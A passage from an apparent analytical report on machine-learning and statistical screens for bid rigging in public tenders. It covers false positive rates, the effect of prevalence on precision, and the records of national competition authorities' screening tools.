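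The milk tenders had few bids, and the cartel may have withheld some. Milk is also a standard product, so honest dairies have less reason than builders to bid far apart. The patterns a classifier learns from cover bids in road building are absent in such a market, but the classifier still produces scores and flags.

### California, where nobody has found a cartel

In all the tests above, the competitive tenders come from markets where authorities had found a cartel. In a rare exception, Imhof and colleagues ran their network on 1,245 paving tenders that California's transportation department issued between 1999 and 2008. No bid-rigging case is known in this market, and an earlier statistical test by Aryal and Gabrielli (2013) found no sign of collusion either. The network classed 94–99% of the tenders as competitive.

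The range comes from two counts. The network flagged 78 tenders (6.3%) when Imhof and colleagues assumed that all the tenders were competitive, but only 11 (0.9%) when they assumed that all were collusive. The assumption shouldn't affect the flags, because a trained classifier doesn't use the labels of the tenders it is tested on. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the two counts may come from separate training runs, which can give different results because training involves random choices.

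If the Californian tenders were all honest, the false positive rate was between 1% and 6%, well below the 16% for competitive tenders across the 11 markets with known cartels. A classifier trained elsewhere therefore doesn't necessarily flag a large share of tenders in a new market.

The result can't establish that the market was honest, because a classifier also produces few flags when it fails to recognize a cartel. If all 78 flags were correct and the network detected 82% of rigged tenders, as it did in Finland, about 95 tenders were rigged, or 8% of the total. If it detected only 22%, as in Ohio, about 355 were rigged, or 28%. The low count is therefore evidence against rigging throughout the market, provided that the network worked at least as well as in Ohio, but it doesn't rule out a local cartel. Flags concentrated on a few firms in one county would deserve a closer look, whereas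 flags scattered over the whole state would look like noise.

The two studies also describe the Californian data differently, although Imhof is an author of both. The 2025 paper assumes that the market was competitive and leaves its bids out of the training data because no court had confirmed any collusion. Hermstrüwer and Imhof's summary lists California among "documented cartel cases". This may be loose wording for a dataset that also includes honest markets. If they did label the Californian bids as collusive, part of their American data would be based on a cartel that nobody has documented.

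### When a whole market is flagged

In the test with 11 markets, the network wrongly flagged 16% of competitive tenders overall, but these errors were concentrated in certain markets. It wrongly flagged 196 of the 613 competitive tenders in Finland, Sweden and Okinawa C (32%), compared with 9 of the 627 in Swiss A, Swiss B, Okinawa A+ and Okinawa B (1.4%).

Chance can't explain why Finland had 98 false positives while Swiss A, with almost as many competitive tenders, had three. If every competitive tender had the same 16% risk of being wrongly flagged, Finland should have had about 49, give or take 13.

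Wrong labels probably account for some of the errors in Okinawa C, where firms may have continued colluding, and perhaps in Sweden, where the researchers had to choose the labels themselves. They are a less likely explanation in Swiss D, where the network wrongly flagged 23 of 38 competitive tenders and the same few firms kept meeting after their cartel had ended.

A high share of flagged tenders in a market is therefore ambiguous evidence of collusion. Huber and Imhof suggest that an authority might open an investigation immediately if a classifier flags more than half of the tenders in a period, and look more closely at the market if it flags between 20% and 50%. Under this rule, the honest tenders in Swiss D would have triggered an investigation, and those in Finland a closer look.

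If a classifier fits a market badly, running it on more tenders from that market doesn't help. A price floor or shared supplier that makes honest bids look rigged will do so in the next hundred tenders too, and the flags will seem to corroborate each other. To tell a poor fit from a cartel, an authority needs information from outside the classifier, such as the buyer's pricing rules, the firms' suppliers, or tenders in the same market that it has good reason to believe were honest.

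## What share of flags would be wrong when most tenders are honest?

Even a classifier that fits its market well produces mostly wrong flags if few of the tenders it screens are rigged. At the error rates that Huber and Imhof measured for their ensemble on Swiss tenders, about three flags in four would be wrong in a market where 5% of tenders are rigged. The classifier would distinguish rigged from honest tenders as well as it did in their study, but it would wrongly flag more honest tenders because it would screen many more of them.

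### From error rates to precision

Before rounding, the ensemble's false positive rate was 14.6% and its false negative rate 17.2%. Suppose an authority runs it on 10,000 tenders, of which 500 are rigged. The ensemble flags 82.8% of the rigged tenders, or 414, and 14.6% of the 9,500 honest ones, or 1,387. Of these 1,801 flags, 77% are wrong.

Bayes' rule, a theorem about how evidence changes a probability, gives the same result for any prevalence p. With FPR for the false positive rate and FNR for the false negative rate:

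precision = p × (1 − FNR) / (p × (1 − FNR) + (1 − p) × FPR)

The numerator is the share of all tenders that are both rigged and flagged, and the denominator is the share that are flagged, rightly or wrongly. The next table applies the formula to 10,000 tenders.

| Prevalence | Rigged tenders flagged | Honest tenders flagged | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 4,223 | 715 | 86% | 84% |
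| 20% | 1,656 | 1,168 | 59% | 85% |
| 10% | 828 | 1,314 | 39% | 85% |
| 5% | 414 | 1,387 | 23% | 85% |
| 1% | 83 | 1,445 | 5% | 85% |

Accuracy hardly changes, because the two error rates are similar and so the mix of honest and collusive tenders has little effect on it. An authority that knew only the accuracy could not tell that precision had fallen sharply.

The first row is the prevalence in Huber and Imhof's data, which is typical of research samples. In the 12 markets with known cartels that Imhof and colleagues (2025) studied, 49% of the tenders were collusive, ranging from 22% for Ohio school milk to 82% in one of the Swiss markets. Researchers use these markets because somebody had already found a cartel there, whereas an authority that screens a whole country's tenders doesn't know in advance which markets have cartels.

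### Why a higher threshold helps so little

Raising the ensemble's threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 gives it a false positive rate of about 10% and a false negative rate of about 30%. At 5% prevalence, it then flags 350 rigged tenders and 950 honest ones. That is 437 fewer wrong flags, but precision rises only from 23% to 27%.

Bayes' rule, written in odds, shows why. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a prevalence of 5% means odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19.

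odds that a flag is right = p / (1 − p) × (1 − FNR) / FPR

The classifier affects precision only through the last fraction, the ratio of its true positive rate to its false positive rate. This ratio is 5.7 at a threshold of 0.5 and 7 at 0.7. The higher threshold cuts the false positive rate by about a third, but it also cuts the true positive rate by about a sixth, which offsets much of the gain.

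At 5% prevalence, the ensemble would have to flag rigged tenders at 19 times the rate of honest ones for half of its flags to be right. If it still caught 82.8% of rigged tenders, its false positive rate would have to fall to 4.4%, less than a third of the measured rate. If it caught only 70%, the false positive rate would have to fall to 3.7%. At 1% prevalence, a classifier that caught 82.8% of rigged tenders could wrongly flag no more than 0.8% of honest ones for half of its flags to be right.

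The same calculation puts other published error rates on a common scale:

| Classifier and test | Ratio | Precision at 5% prevalence | Precision at 20% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built Swiss rule, complete cartels | 3.3 | 15% | 45% |
| Huber and Imhof, ensemble, unseen Swiss cartels | 3.8 | 17% | 49% |
| Huber and Imhof, ensemble, random splits | 5.7 | 23% | 59% |
| Huber and Imhof, lasso, unseen Swiss cartels | 6.1 | 24% | 60% |
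| Huber and Imhof, ensemble, threshold of 0.7 | 7.0 | 27% | 64% |
| Imhof and Wallimann, groups of firms in Okinawa | 14 | 42% | 78% |

The hand-built rule has a lower false positive rate than the ensemble at its default threshold (10% against 14.6%), but a larger share of its flags would be wrong because it catches only a third of the rigged tenders. That share would be higher still for unseen European cartels, where the random forest in *Public procurement cartels* wrongly flagged 43% of competitive contracts. Even if that forest had caught every collusive contract, only 11% of its flags would be correct at 5% prevalence.

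The figures for groups of firms look best, but collusive groups may be much rarer than collusive tenders. A cartel of eight among 75 firms accounts for 56 of the 67,525 possible groups of three, or less than 0.1%. Many of the other groups drop out because their firms never bid in the same tenders, which raises the share. Still, an authority can't assume that a market with 5% rigged tenders also has 5% collusive groups.

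These figures are for a single flag. Several flags on the same firms can be stronger evidence if they don't share a cause.

### What a score of 0.7 means

A suspicion score needs the same correction, because the formula that gave tender A a score of 0.86 comes from data in which 51% of tenders were rigged. To find out what a score means at another prevalence, an analyst replaces the odds of collusion in the training data with the odds in the market. For a score of 0.7 and a prevalence of 5%, the steps are:

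1. Convert the score to odds: 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.33.
2. Divide by the odds in the training data, which had 299 rigged and 285 competitive tenders: 2.33 / 1.05 = 2.22. This is the evidence from the bids alone.
3. Multiply by the odds in the market: 2.22 × 5/95 = 0.117.
4. Convert back to a probability: 0.117 / 1.117 = 10%.

A score of 0.9 becomes a 31% probability of collusion, and tender A's 0.86 becomes 24%. A score of 0.5 becomes 5%, so a tender that only just reaches the default threshold is no more likely to be rigged than one picked at random. The precision of all flags at that threshold is higher, at 23%, because many rigged tenders score well above 0.5. Collusion is more likely than not only when the score exceeds 0.95.

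Rescaling doesn't change the order of the tenders. In the two-screen formula it only lowers the constant, from 1.74 to −1.25. An authority that investigates the 50 highest scores would still pick the same 50 tenders, but would have a more realistic idea of how many are rigged.

Step 2 has to use the training odds that the algorithm effectively worked with. The Japanese models of Gomes and colleagues gave the two classes equal weight, so their training odds are 1 to 1, even though only 8% of the bids were collusive.

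Rescaling also assumes that only the mix of honest and collusive tenders has changed. If honest bids in the new market lie closer together than in the training data, as they do under Okinawa's price limits, the rescaled probabilities will still be too high.

Finally, the scores have to be calibrated. A classifier is calibrated if about 70% of the cases it scores at 0.7 are collusive, and likewise for every other score. To check this, an analyst sorts test cases into bands by score and compares the average score in each band with the share that is collusive. A model can rank tenders well and still be badly calibrated. For example, if 700 of a random forest's 1,000 trees vote for collusion, the probability of collusion is not necessarily 70%.

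Poor calibration matters a great deal after rescaling. Suppose that 80% of the test tenders with a score of 0.9 are rigged, instead of 90%. At 5% prevalence, a tender with that score would then have a 17% probability of being rigged, instead of 31%.

Huber and Imhof report a mean squared error of 0.119 for their ensemble. This is the average squared difference between the score and the truth, coded as 1 for collusion and 0 for competition. Scoring every case 0.5 would give an error of 0.25. But the error depends on both calibration and how well the scores separate the two classes, so a low value doesn't prove that the scores are calibrated.

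Their error rates allow a rougher check. When the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the ensemble stops flagging about 13% of rigged tenders and 5% of competitive ones. Across the 584 tenders, that is about 38 rigged and 13 competitive tenders with scores between 0.5 and 0.7. Around 75% of these are therefore rigged, slightly more than the 50–70% that calibrated scores would imply. The rates at 0.7 are approximate, and a false positive rate of 8.5% instead of 10% would bring the share into that range. This check therefore gives no sign that the ensemble's scores are too high, but it doesn't cover scores above 0.9, which matter most at low prevalence.

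### How common is bid rigging?

The 5% in these examples is an assumption. Nobody knows what share of tenders is rigged, and the share depends on which markets and years an authority screens.

The best-known statistics on hidden cartels, such as the 10–20% that Imhof and colleagues (2026) cite, measure the chance that an authority catches a cartel in a given year, not how common collusion is. Several of these estimates are based on how long detected cartels had lasted. In *Probability of cartel detection in Spain*, García-Verdugo, Merino and Martín (2019) applied this method to 70 cartels that the Spanish authority had ruled on between 2011 and 2018, which had lasted 9.4 years on average. If a cartel runs the same risk of ending every year, its expected life is 1 divided by that risk, so an average of 9.4 years implies a risk of about 11%, close to the published estimate of 10.7%. According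 to García-Verdugo and colleagues, earlier work with the same model found 13–17% for the United States and about 13% for the European Union.

The method assumes that cartels end only when they are detected. Some collapse on their own, so the estimate is the risk of ending for any reason, and the risk of detection must be lower. The data also exclude cartels that nobody caught. A cartel's recorded start is only the earliest date for which investigators found evidence. If it started earlier, it lasted longer and the yearly risk was smaller.

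Ormosi (2011), in *A tip of the iceberg*, used a different method, borrowed from ecology. Biologists can estimate how easily they catch an animal by marking and releasing the ones they trap, then counting how many they trap again. Ormosi treated firms in European Commission cartel cases as the animals and repeat offenders as the recaptures, and concluded that authorities discover less than a fifth of cartels. This too is an upper limit, because the estimate covers only firms that the Commission caught at least once, and firms it never caught are presumably harder to catch.

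The share of tenders that are rigged cannot be calculated from the detection rate alone, even if that rate is known exactly. In the Spanish model, 1.92 new cartels form each year and 10.7% of existing ones end, which implies about 18 active cartels at any time, counting only the kind that the authority eventually catches. If each rigged 50 tenders a year, the total would be 900. With the same detection rate, that would be 5% of all tenders if public buyers issued 18,000 a year, but only 1% if they issued 90,000. The Spanish data also include cartels that do not rig public tenders.

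Estimates of harm have the same limitation. Davies and Ormosi calculate, on cautious assumptions, that undetected cartels do at least twice as much harm as detected ones, but their estimate does not compare rigged tenders with honest ones.

Tests on bids come closer to measuring how common collusion is. *A Study of Bid-rigging in Procurement Auctions* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and Shimamoto, 2022) examines auctions in which the two lowest bids almost tied. If firms compete, chance decides who wins such an auction, so narrow winners and narrow losers should have won about the same amount of work in the preceding months. If a cartel takes turns, the winner will tend to have won less. In Indonesian public works auctions from 2004 to 2008, narrow winners had won clearly less recent work than narrow losers. There was no clear gap between the second- and third-lowest bidders, whose order doesn't matter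 to a cartel.

Kawai and colleagues converted this gap into a share of auctions by measuring recent work on a scale from 0 to 1. Competitive auctions add nothing to the average gap, and a rigged auction can add at most 1, so an average gap of 0.03 means that at least 3% of the near-tied auctions were not competitive. The minimum for electronic procurement was 5%. The true shares are probably higher. Both figures would double if the typical gap in a rigged auction were 0.5, and the test detects only cartels that rotate contracts. The test showed no evidence of rotation in Georgia, Mongolia, Malta or California, but this doesn't rule out small cartels or other forms of bid rigging there.

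Evidence from Japan suggests that collusion can be far more common. Kawai and Nakabayashi (2022), in *Detecting Large-Scale Collusion in Procurement Auctions*, studied about 42,000 government construction auctions. When every bid was above the buyer's secret reserve price, the firms bid again. Chassang and Kawai (2025), in *Collusion in Public Procurement*, report that the lowest bidder stayed lowest more than 95% of the time, even when the first bids had almost tied, while the second and third bidders swapped places about half the time. Kawai and Nakabayashi identified over 1,000 firms whose conduct was inconsistent with competition, and these firms won about 37% of the projects. The prevalence of collusion could be higher or lower than 37%, because these firms may have won some contracts honestly and the test may have missed other firms that colluded.

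A related method checks whether losing bids are rarely close to the winning one. If they are, the winner could have asked for slightly more and still won, and a firm that was competing would raise its bids. *Missing Bids* describes how to calculate the largest share of bidding decisions that competition could explain, which leaves a minimum for the non-competitive share. In the Japanese city of Tsuchiura, bidding 0.08% more would hardly have changed a firm's chance of winning, so at least some of the bidding there can't have been competitive.

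It is tempting to estimate prevalence from the classifier's own flags instead, by rearranging the formula for the share of tenders that it flags:

p = (share flagged − FPR) / (1 − FNR − FPR)

In the example with 10,000 tenders, the ensemble flags 18%, and the formula correctly returns a prevalence of 5%. But the formula is only accurate if the error rates are exactly right for the market. With the same number of flags, a false positive rate of 18% instead of 14.6% would imply almost no rigging, and a rate of 10% would imply a prevalence of 11%. For the Swiss railway tenders, the formula gives a prevalence below zero, because Wallimann and Sticher's classifier flagged fewer cases than its false positive rate alone would predict.

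Because there is so little evidence on how common collusion is, an authority does better to calculate precision for a range of prevalences than for a single one. If between 1% and 20% of tenders are collusive, between 5% and 59% of the Swiss ensemble's flags would be right.

### Screening where cartels are more likely

An authority can choose which markets to screen, even though it can't change how common bid rigging is. The OECD distinguishes behavioural screens, which check firms' conduct for signs of a cartel, from structural screens, which identify markets where a cartel could easily form. Such markets tend to have few competitors, high barriers to entry, frequent tenders, stable demand and a standard product. The OECD suggests that authorities can use structural screens to pick markets and then run behavioural screens in them.

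Suppose that a structural screen selects 2,000 of the 10,000 tenders, including 300 of the 500 rigged ones. Prevalence in the selected markets is then 15%. The ensemble flags 248 rigged tenders and 248 honest ones, so half of its flags are right. When the threshold was raised to 0.7 across all 10,000 tenders, only 27% were right. However, a screened search misses the 200 rigged tenders in the other markets, so the authority finds 248 instead of 414. A credible complaint about a market can raise precision in the same way. If half of the tenders in the markets that attract such complaints are rigged, 85% of the ensemble's flags there will be right.

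The gain may be smaller in practice because some of the conditions that help cartels, such as a standard product and similar costs, also make honest bids look alike. If the false positive rate in the selected markets were 25% instead of 14.6%, precision would be 37% instead of 50%.

A structural screen can also exclude markets that contain cartels. Imhof and colleagues (2026) checked the Ticino road-building market against 11 features that affect how easily firms collude. Nine favoured collusion, but two did not, because the market had 17 active firms and their capacities were unequal. An authority that screened only markets with a few firms of similar capacity would have missed the Ticino cartel.

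## What have competition authorities done with flags so far?

Authorities in several countries have opened cases because a screening tool flagged a tender or a group of firms, and some of those cases ended in fines. Most of the cases with a known outcome began with simple screens or with scoring systems in which officials assigned points to warning signs, and trained classifiers have a much shorter record.

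The OECD cites a 2016 survey in which 15 of 27 competition authorities said they did some screening. In 2025, Network Law Review's *Computational Antitrust* compared 25 agencies and found that bid-rigging detection was their most common specific use of computational tools. But "AI" and "algorithm" are used loosely in this field, and a press release may describe a trained classifier and a points system in the same terms. The error rates that researchers have measured for trained classifiers don't apply to a points system.

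### South Korea's points system

The Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC) has run its Bid Rigging Indicator Analysis System (BRIAS) since 2006. BRIAS collects tender data from public buyers and scores each tender out of 100. The KFTC explained the scoring in a note for the OECD's *Data Screening Tools for Competition Investigations* (2022). In ordinary tenders for goods and services, a winning price of at least 99% of what the buyer expected to pay earns 40 points, the maximum for this indicator. A price between 98% and 99% earns 35. Other indicators include the number of bidders. Officials set the points based on past KFTC decisions, so BRIAS is a system of weighted indicators rather than a trained classifier.

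If a tender scores above 85, BRIAS groups it with other tenders for the same product and grades the group's record over three years. The final score is 70% the tender's own points and 30% this grade, and it determines how closely the KFTC monitors the market. An investigation opens only if one officer, who also has other investigations to run, picks the case after adding information such as links between the bidders. The KFTC admits that this officer has no fixed criteria and may make mistakes or biased choices.

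The first version of BRIAS applied the same four indicators to every kind of tender, which caused predictable errors. In contracts that combine design and construction, firms spend heavily on their designs and recover the money through their prices, and the buyer chooses partly on quality. High prices are therefore normal in these tenders and don't suggest a cartel, but BRIAS scored the tenders like purchases of office supplies. It also listed about 1,000 suspicious tenders a year without grouping them, more than investigators could use. By September 2015, after almost ten years, BRIAS had uncovered three cases.

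In an overhaul finished in January 2018, the KFTC wrote separate indicators for different types of tender and extended the system to smaller purchases. The number of tenders scoring 85 or more fell from 1,227 in 2017 to 297 in 2021, even though BRIAS was taking in more data, and the KFTC credits the new indicators. The shorter list is easier to work through, but nobody has shown that a larger share of it is rigged. Some of the 930 or so tenders that dropped off may also have been rigged.

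The KFTC and the OECD have published several counts of cases, which are easy to mix up:

| Period | What the source counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 to September 2015 | cases that BRIAS uncovered | 3 |
| 2007 to 2021 | cases investigated with BRIAS and sanctioned | 16, of which 13 from 2018 on |
| 2018 to 2021 | cases the KFTC opened on its own initiative | 26 |
| 2018 to 2021 | of those 26, cases that ended in fines | 9 |
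| 2018 to 2021 | of those 26, cases that ended in warnings | 4 |
| Eight years to June 2026 | cases with remedies and fines | 10 |

The counts up to 2021 are consistent if the OECD's 13 recent sanctions are the nine fines and four warnings. That leaves 13 of the 26 cases with no stated outcome. Some may still have been open when the KFTC wrote its note, and others may have ended without proof of collusion.

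The last row, from Korea's note for the OECD's *Competition and Corruption in Public Procurement* (2026), is harder to reconcile. If nine cases had ended in fines by 2021, a total of ten leaves room for only one more. Yet the KFTC describes at least two later ones. In 2022 it fined five firms 2.1 billion won for rigging a tender for manhole covers. *Recent Competition Policies and Cases on Bid Rigging in Korea* (Son, 2025) describes the other case, which involved contracts awarded between 2019 and 2023 for a water-treatment chemical. The periods or the definitions must differ slightly. Still, fines based on BRIAS seem to have become rarer since 2021, while the number of analyses rose from 30,496 that year to 40,170 in 2023.

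Son, a KFTC official, compares BRIAS to a surveillance camera because it gives investigators leads but can't prove an agreement. When somebody complains about a tender, KFTC investigators also use BRIAS to look up how often the same firms have bid in the same tenders and who won. A sanction in such a case shows that BRIAS was useful, but the cartel was detected through the complaint. A second overhaul, planned for 2026, will add failed tenders, each round of repeated bidding and networks of firms.

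### How weak screens found a Swiss cartel

The See-Gaster case is the clearest example of simple screens starting an investigation that ended in fines. Imhof, Karagök and Rutz describe the method in *Screening for Bid-Rigging: Does It Work?* (2017), which the CMA cites in its argument for screening. The first of its four steps was to flag tenders in which the losing bids were close to each other but clearly above the winning bid. The other three were to check which firms repeatedly appeared together in flagged tenders, where they did so, and whether their bids suggested that they were taking turns to win. The Swiss Competition Commission opened its investigation in 2013 and in 2016 fined eight road builders about 5 million francs in total.

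The success is surprising because such a rule does badly on single tenders. In the test described earlier, the hand-built Swiss rule flagged only 33% of the tenders rigged by complete cartels and wrongly flagged 10% of the competitive ones. It did even worse where outsiders also bid.

Looking for the same firms across many tenders makes up for much of this weakness. Suppose a group of firms has bid in 50 tenders with no outside bidders. At the rates above, a cartel would collect 16 or 17 flags and an honest group about five. An authority could notice that gap even though two-thirds of the rigged tenders went unflagged. But the figure of five assumes ordinary bidding habits, and three honest firms that buy asphalt from the same plant could easily collect more.

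The See-Gaster case shows that the method can find a cartel, but it provides little evidence of how often the method flags honest firms. Estimating that rate would require knowing how many other groups looked suspicious at each step and what happened to them.

Denmark's competition authority has tried to spread the cost of building such tools. In 2022, according to the OECD, it was developing its cartel-screening tool, Bid Viewer, with several other authorities and discussing screens with more than 15 authorities. Like BRIAS, Bid Viewer searches digital procurement data for signs of bid rigging. A common tool could make error rates easier to compare between countries if the authorities also shared what their investigators found after each flag.

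### Cérebro and the use of documents

Brazil's competition authority, CADE, built Cérebro ("the brain") to look for signs of collusion beyond suspicious prices. It combines public and private databases and runs statistical tests based on research, economic theory and earlier cases. According to the OECD, it looks for missing bids, cover bids, rotation, stable market shares and bidders that seem to take part only to lose. Cérebro also compares the wording of bids and file metadata, which can record who created a document and when.

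Documents can be much better evidence than prices. Shared costs explain why two honest firms bid close together, but not why their bids contain the same spelling mistake or come from the same computer. These similarities can also have innocent explanations, such as a consultant who prepares bids for several clients. An investigator can check that explanation by asking the consultant, but has no similarly direct way to find out what produced a suspicious coefficient of variation. Singapore's authority combines the two kinds of evidence. Its Bid Rigging Detection Tool flags tenders from their prices and bidding patterns, and software under development in 2022 then compares the documents in those tenders sentence by sentence.

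CADE opened its first investigation based on Cérebro in 2018. It concerned 14 companies and more than 500 public tenders involving firefighters, according to the CMA. In December 2025 CADE opened proceedings against 16 companies and 15 individuals over engineering contracts from 2016 to 2024. The affected tenders were worth an estimated $2.2 billion, and investigators had used Cérebro and other tools to map the bidding. One of Cérebro's purposes is to supply evidence for dawn raids, and a flag has helped CADE obtain a search warrant.

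These cases are large, but opening a case doesn't confirm that the flag was correct. The 2025 proceedings may end without a finding against some or all of the accused. A count of "cartels found by Cérebro" would be the same even if a third of the 16 companies turned out to be innocent.

### A British tool that could not learn

In 2017 the CMA released Screening for Cartels, a free program developed with the procurement data company Spend Network. Public buyers downloaded it and ran it on their own tenders. The program applied 12 pass-or-fail tests to the number and pattern of bids, their prices, and signs in the documents that a bidder had made little effort or shared a file with a rival. It then combined the results into a weighted suspicion score. The CMA told buyers that a high score was a reason to look at the bids again and ask questions, not proof of a cartel.

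The CMA withdrew the program in January 2020. The OECD attributes the failure largely to the way the CMA distributed it. Legal problems over who owned the data had ruled out a central database, so each buyer's copy worked alone. If a hospital investigated a high score and found nothing, it had no way to correct the score that the next hospital would see. Critics also objected that the weights came from theory and were arbitrary. Because no results came back to the CMA, it couldn't have tested that criticism.

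Its successor is instead run by the CMA's own analysts, on data that buyers supply. The CMA announced a trial in January 2025, when its chief executive called the pilot with one government department a success, according to DLA Piper's *CMA unveils AI-powered tool to combat bid-rigging in public procurement* (2025). By September 2026 the CMA was running its Bid Rigging Intelligence Tool (BRIT) in pilots that included the departments for education, justice, and work and pensions. The CMA says these pilots are producing "promising leads", but it doesn't give the number of leads or an error rate.

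The CMA also has an open investigation into roofing work for schools, which it started in December 2024. The CMA doesn't attribute the case to the education department's pilot of BRIT.

BRIT's main limitation is missing data. Britain publishes who won a contract but doesn't collect losing bids centrally, so BRIT depends on what each department has kept. Other governments are trying to remove this obstacle by law. A German draft law from June 2026 would let the competition authority screen procurement data without prior suspicion, and Ireland is preparing a bill to give its authority access to such data.

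In the same policy paper, the CMA also uses flags less convincingly, as evidence of how common bid rigging is. It cites *Public procurement cartels* for the finding that about a third of 3.3 million European contracts showed patterns associated with collusion. But that study's random forest had a 43% false positive rate on unseen cartels, and a classifier with that rate would flag more than a third of contracts even in a market with no collusion. The CMA seems not to rely on the one-third figure, since it assumes a prevalence of only 2–5% when it estimates the cost of bid rigging.

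### Trained classifiers in the field

The best-documented classifier in regular use is BRAVA, which Spain's competition authority, the CNMC, has run since 2023. The CNMC describes it in a paper for the OECD's *Ex Officio Investigations* (2024). The CNMC trains it on bids from proven cartels and on others that it considers competitive. BRAVA uses more than 20 screens, together with procurement and company records, to label each bid as probably collusive or probably competitive. The CNMC can classify individual bids because it receives losing bids through a private channel. By July 2025 its database held more than 4.3 million contracts.

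The CNMC reports a success rate of at least 90% in tests, and its president said the rate often reached 99% (Fernandez, 2025, *Investigative Techniques and Digital Tools in a Modern Enforcement World*). Neither source separates false positives from false negatives or gives the share of collusive bids in the test data, and a 90% success rate is hard to interpret without that share.

The share of BRAVA's flags that are correct depends heavily on where its accuracy falls between 90% and 99%. Suppose, generously, that it classifies collusive and competitive bids equally well, and that 5% of the bids it screens are collusive. About 32% of its flags would be correct at 90% accuracy, compared with 84% at 99%. The tests may also have been too easy if bids from the same cartel were in both the training set and the test set.

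BRAVA's best-known success began when public buyers in Madrid and Aragon noticed something odd in tenders to supply food to institutions such as hospitals and prisons, and reported it, as Spanish law requires. The CNMC then ran BRAVA on other tenders and found more suspicious patterns. It eventually identified three separate cartels and in 2024 fined seven companies €3.13 million, plus €176,100 for five of their executives. Starting from complaints is a sensible way to use a classifier, but the case therefore provides little evidence of how BRAVA performs without them.

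Fernandez named false positives as a challenge, warning of "unjustly targeting firms". The CNMC's next project is ATENEA, an AI agent that will analyse and interpret BRAVA's flags. An agent with access to the tender documents might find an innocent explanation for a flag faster than an analyst could. But if it has only the data BRAVA used, its agreement with a flag adds little evidence of collusion.

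Turkey and Russia have announced AI systems without explaining how they work, so it isn't clear whether either is a trained classifier. In July 2026 the head of Turkey's competition authority said it was running its algorithms on the procurement agency's datasets to find firms whose behaviour resembled known violations, according to Haberler's *Kamu ihalelerinde yapay zeka destekli denetim başladı* (2026). He gave no count of cases.

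Russia's authority said in October 2026 that it had opened its first case on a suspected cartel that its system, Antikartel, had found by itself. According to Kapustina's *ФАС впервые возбудила дело о картеле с помощью ИИ* (2026), a news report based on the authority's statement, the case concerns two companies and the upkeep of school and nursery buildings near Moscow. The authority accuses them of faking competition between 2024 and 2026 to keep prices up. It built Antikartel in 2025 and began using the system's AI in 2026. The companies' guilt is unproven, so it is not yet known whether this first flag was right.

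### Numbers that don't count flags

The US Procurement Collusion Strike Force brings together prosecutors, the FBI and the inspectors general of federal agencies. By its fifth anniversary in 2024, it reported more than 145 criminal investigations, over 60 guilty pleas and convictions, and more than 39,000 people trained. These totals don't show how many investigations started with a statistical flag and how many with an official noticing something suspicious.

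The same goes for cases that an authority opens "on its own initiative". Fernandez put these at about 70% of the cartels Spain detected from 2018 to 2024, but BRAVA existed for only the last two of those years. Half of the European Commission's current cartel cases began on its own initiative, but these can likewise include cases prompted by tips and market studies. Portugal's authority found cartels in security services and high-voltage cables after it gained access to national tender data in 2018, but its dedicated platform, Screen-IT, was still in the last phase of development in 2026.

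### Why the case record gives no error rate

Authorities announce a case when they raid, charge or fine somebody, but they don't report the flags they dropped. Even a full list of dropped flags wouldn't reveal the false positive rate, since a dropped flag isn't always wrong.

Korea's published figures allow only rough bounds on the error rates of BRIAS. If Son's count of analyses and the KFTC's count of high scores cover the same tenders, BRIAS gave 297 of 30,496 tenders a high score in 2021, or about 1%. If at least 80% of all the tenders were honest, the false positive rate was at most about 1.2%, even if every flag was wrong. That is far below the 15% of Huber and Imhof's ensemble. But with so few flags, BRIAS probably missed many cartels. If 5% of the tenders were rigged, or 1,525 tenders, it missed at least 80% of them even if every flag was right.

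Precision could still be anything from 0% to 100%. Dividing cases by flags doesn't help, because a single case can account for one flag or dozens. The two firms in the water-treatment case, for example, won 31 contracts between them. The flags behind the 26 cases opened from 2018 to 2021 were also presumably more likely than average to be correct, because an officer chose those cases when something besides the score looked wrong.

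Schrepel and Ribera Martinez (2026), in *Computational Antitrust Worldwide*, collected accounts from 30 agencies and found that some now report precision, recall and false positive rates, which agencies had almost never done in earlier editions. This is progress, but an authority can measure all three on old cases with known labels, as researchers do, and still not know how many of last year's flags were wrong.

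Many authorities fear that cartels would adapt if they knew about the screens. The OECD reports that these authorities often keep their screens secret and rarely disclose their methods or success rates. Other authorities publicize their screens to deter cartels, as the KFTC does when it mentions BRIAS in press releases. The OECD also points out that most methods are already in the academic literature, and that a cartel could hide completely only by not raising prices.

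That last argument underestimates how easily a cartel can hide from a particular tool. On Korea's published scale, a cartel that wins at 98.9% of the expected price gets five points fewer than one that wins at 99%, so that small a price cut would bring a tender with 87 points below 85. This is a good reason to keep such details secret.

The case for hiding the results is much weaker. The CMA recommends that the government report on leads, referrals and investigations but withhold methods and any "evaluation data that could help firms evade screening". Read broadly, that exception could cover error rates. But a cartel that learned that 60% of an authority's investigated flags had uncovered no collusion would still not know which bids to change.

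## What does a wrong flag cost firms, authorities and taxpayers?

A wrong flag costs very little if an analyst quickly finds an innocent explanation, such as four bidders buying asphalt from the same plant. The firms never hear about it, and the authority loses a few hours. If nobody finds the explanation in time, the flag can lead to a dawn raid and years of legal work. The next table shows who pays at each stage and the evidence for how much.

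| Stage | Who pays | Evidence on the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Desk review | the authority | apparently none |
| Information request | the authority and the firms | lawyers' opinions |
| Dawn raid | the authority, the firms and their shareholders | lawyers' opinions, and share prices of mostly guilty firms |
| Formal proceedings | the authority, the firms and their shareholders | length of some cases that ended without a finding |
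| Exclusion from tenders | the firms, their workers and taxpayers | jobs and pay at Brazilian firms that broke the rules |

Authorities don't publish how many flags reach each stage, so nobody can calculate the average cost of a wrong flag. Most wrong flags are probably dismissed at the desk review. If so, most of the harm to firms would come from a few raids on honest ones.

### Information requests and raids

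When an authority requests information, the firm must search its records and usually pays a lawyer to check the answers. In a dawn raid, officials copy documents and data themselves.

Most of what is known about the burden on firms comes from their lawyers. For *Support Study for the Evaluation of Regulations 1/2003 and 773/2004*, Steppe, Devroe and colleagues (2024) interviewed 226 outside and in-house lawyers for the European Commission. Of the 165 who commented on the efficiency of inspections, 21% called them burdensome and 19% mentioned the resources both sides had to commit. About 13% questioned whether inspections were efficient compared with information requests, which are more targeted and less disruptive. Only about four people stressed the psychological effects and the burden on small firms. These are opinions rather than measurements, from people who represent the firms that authorities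 inspect.

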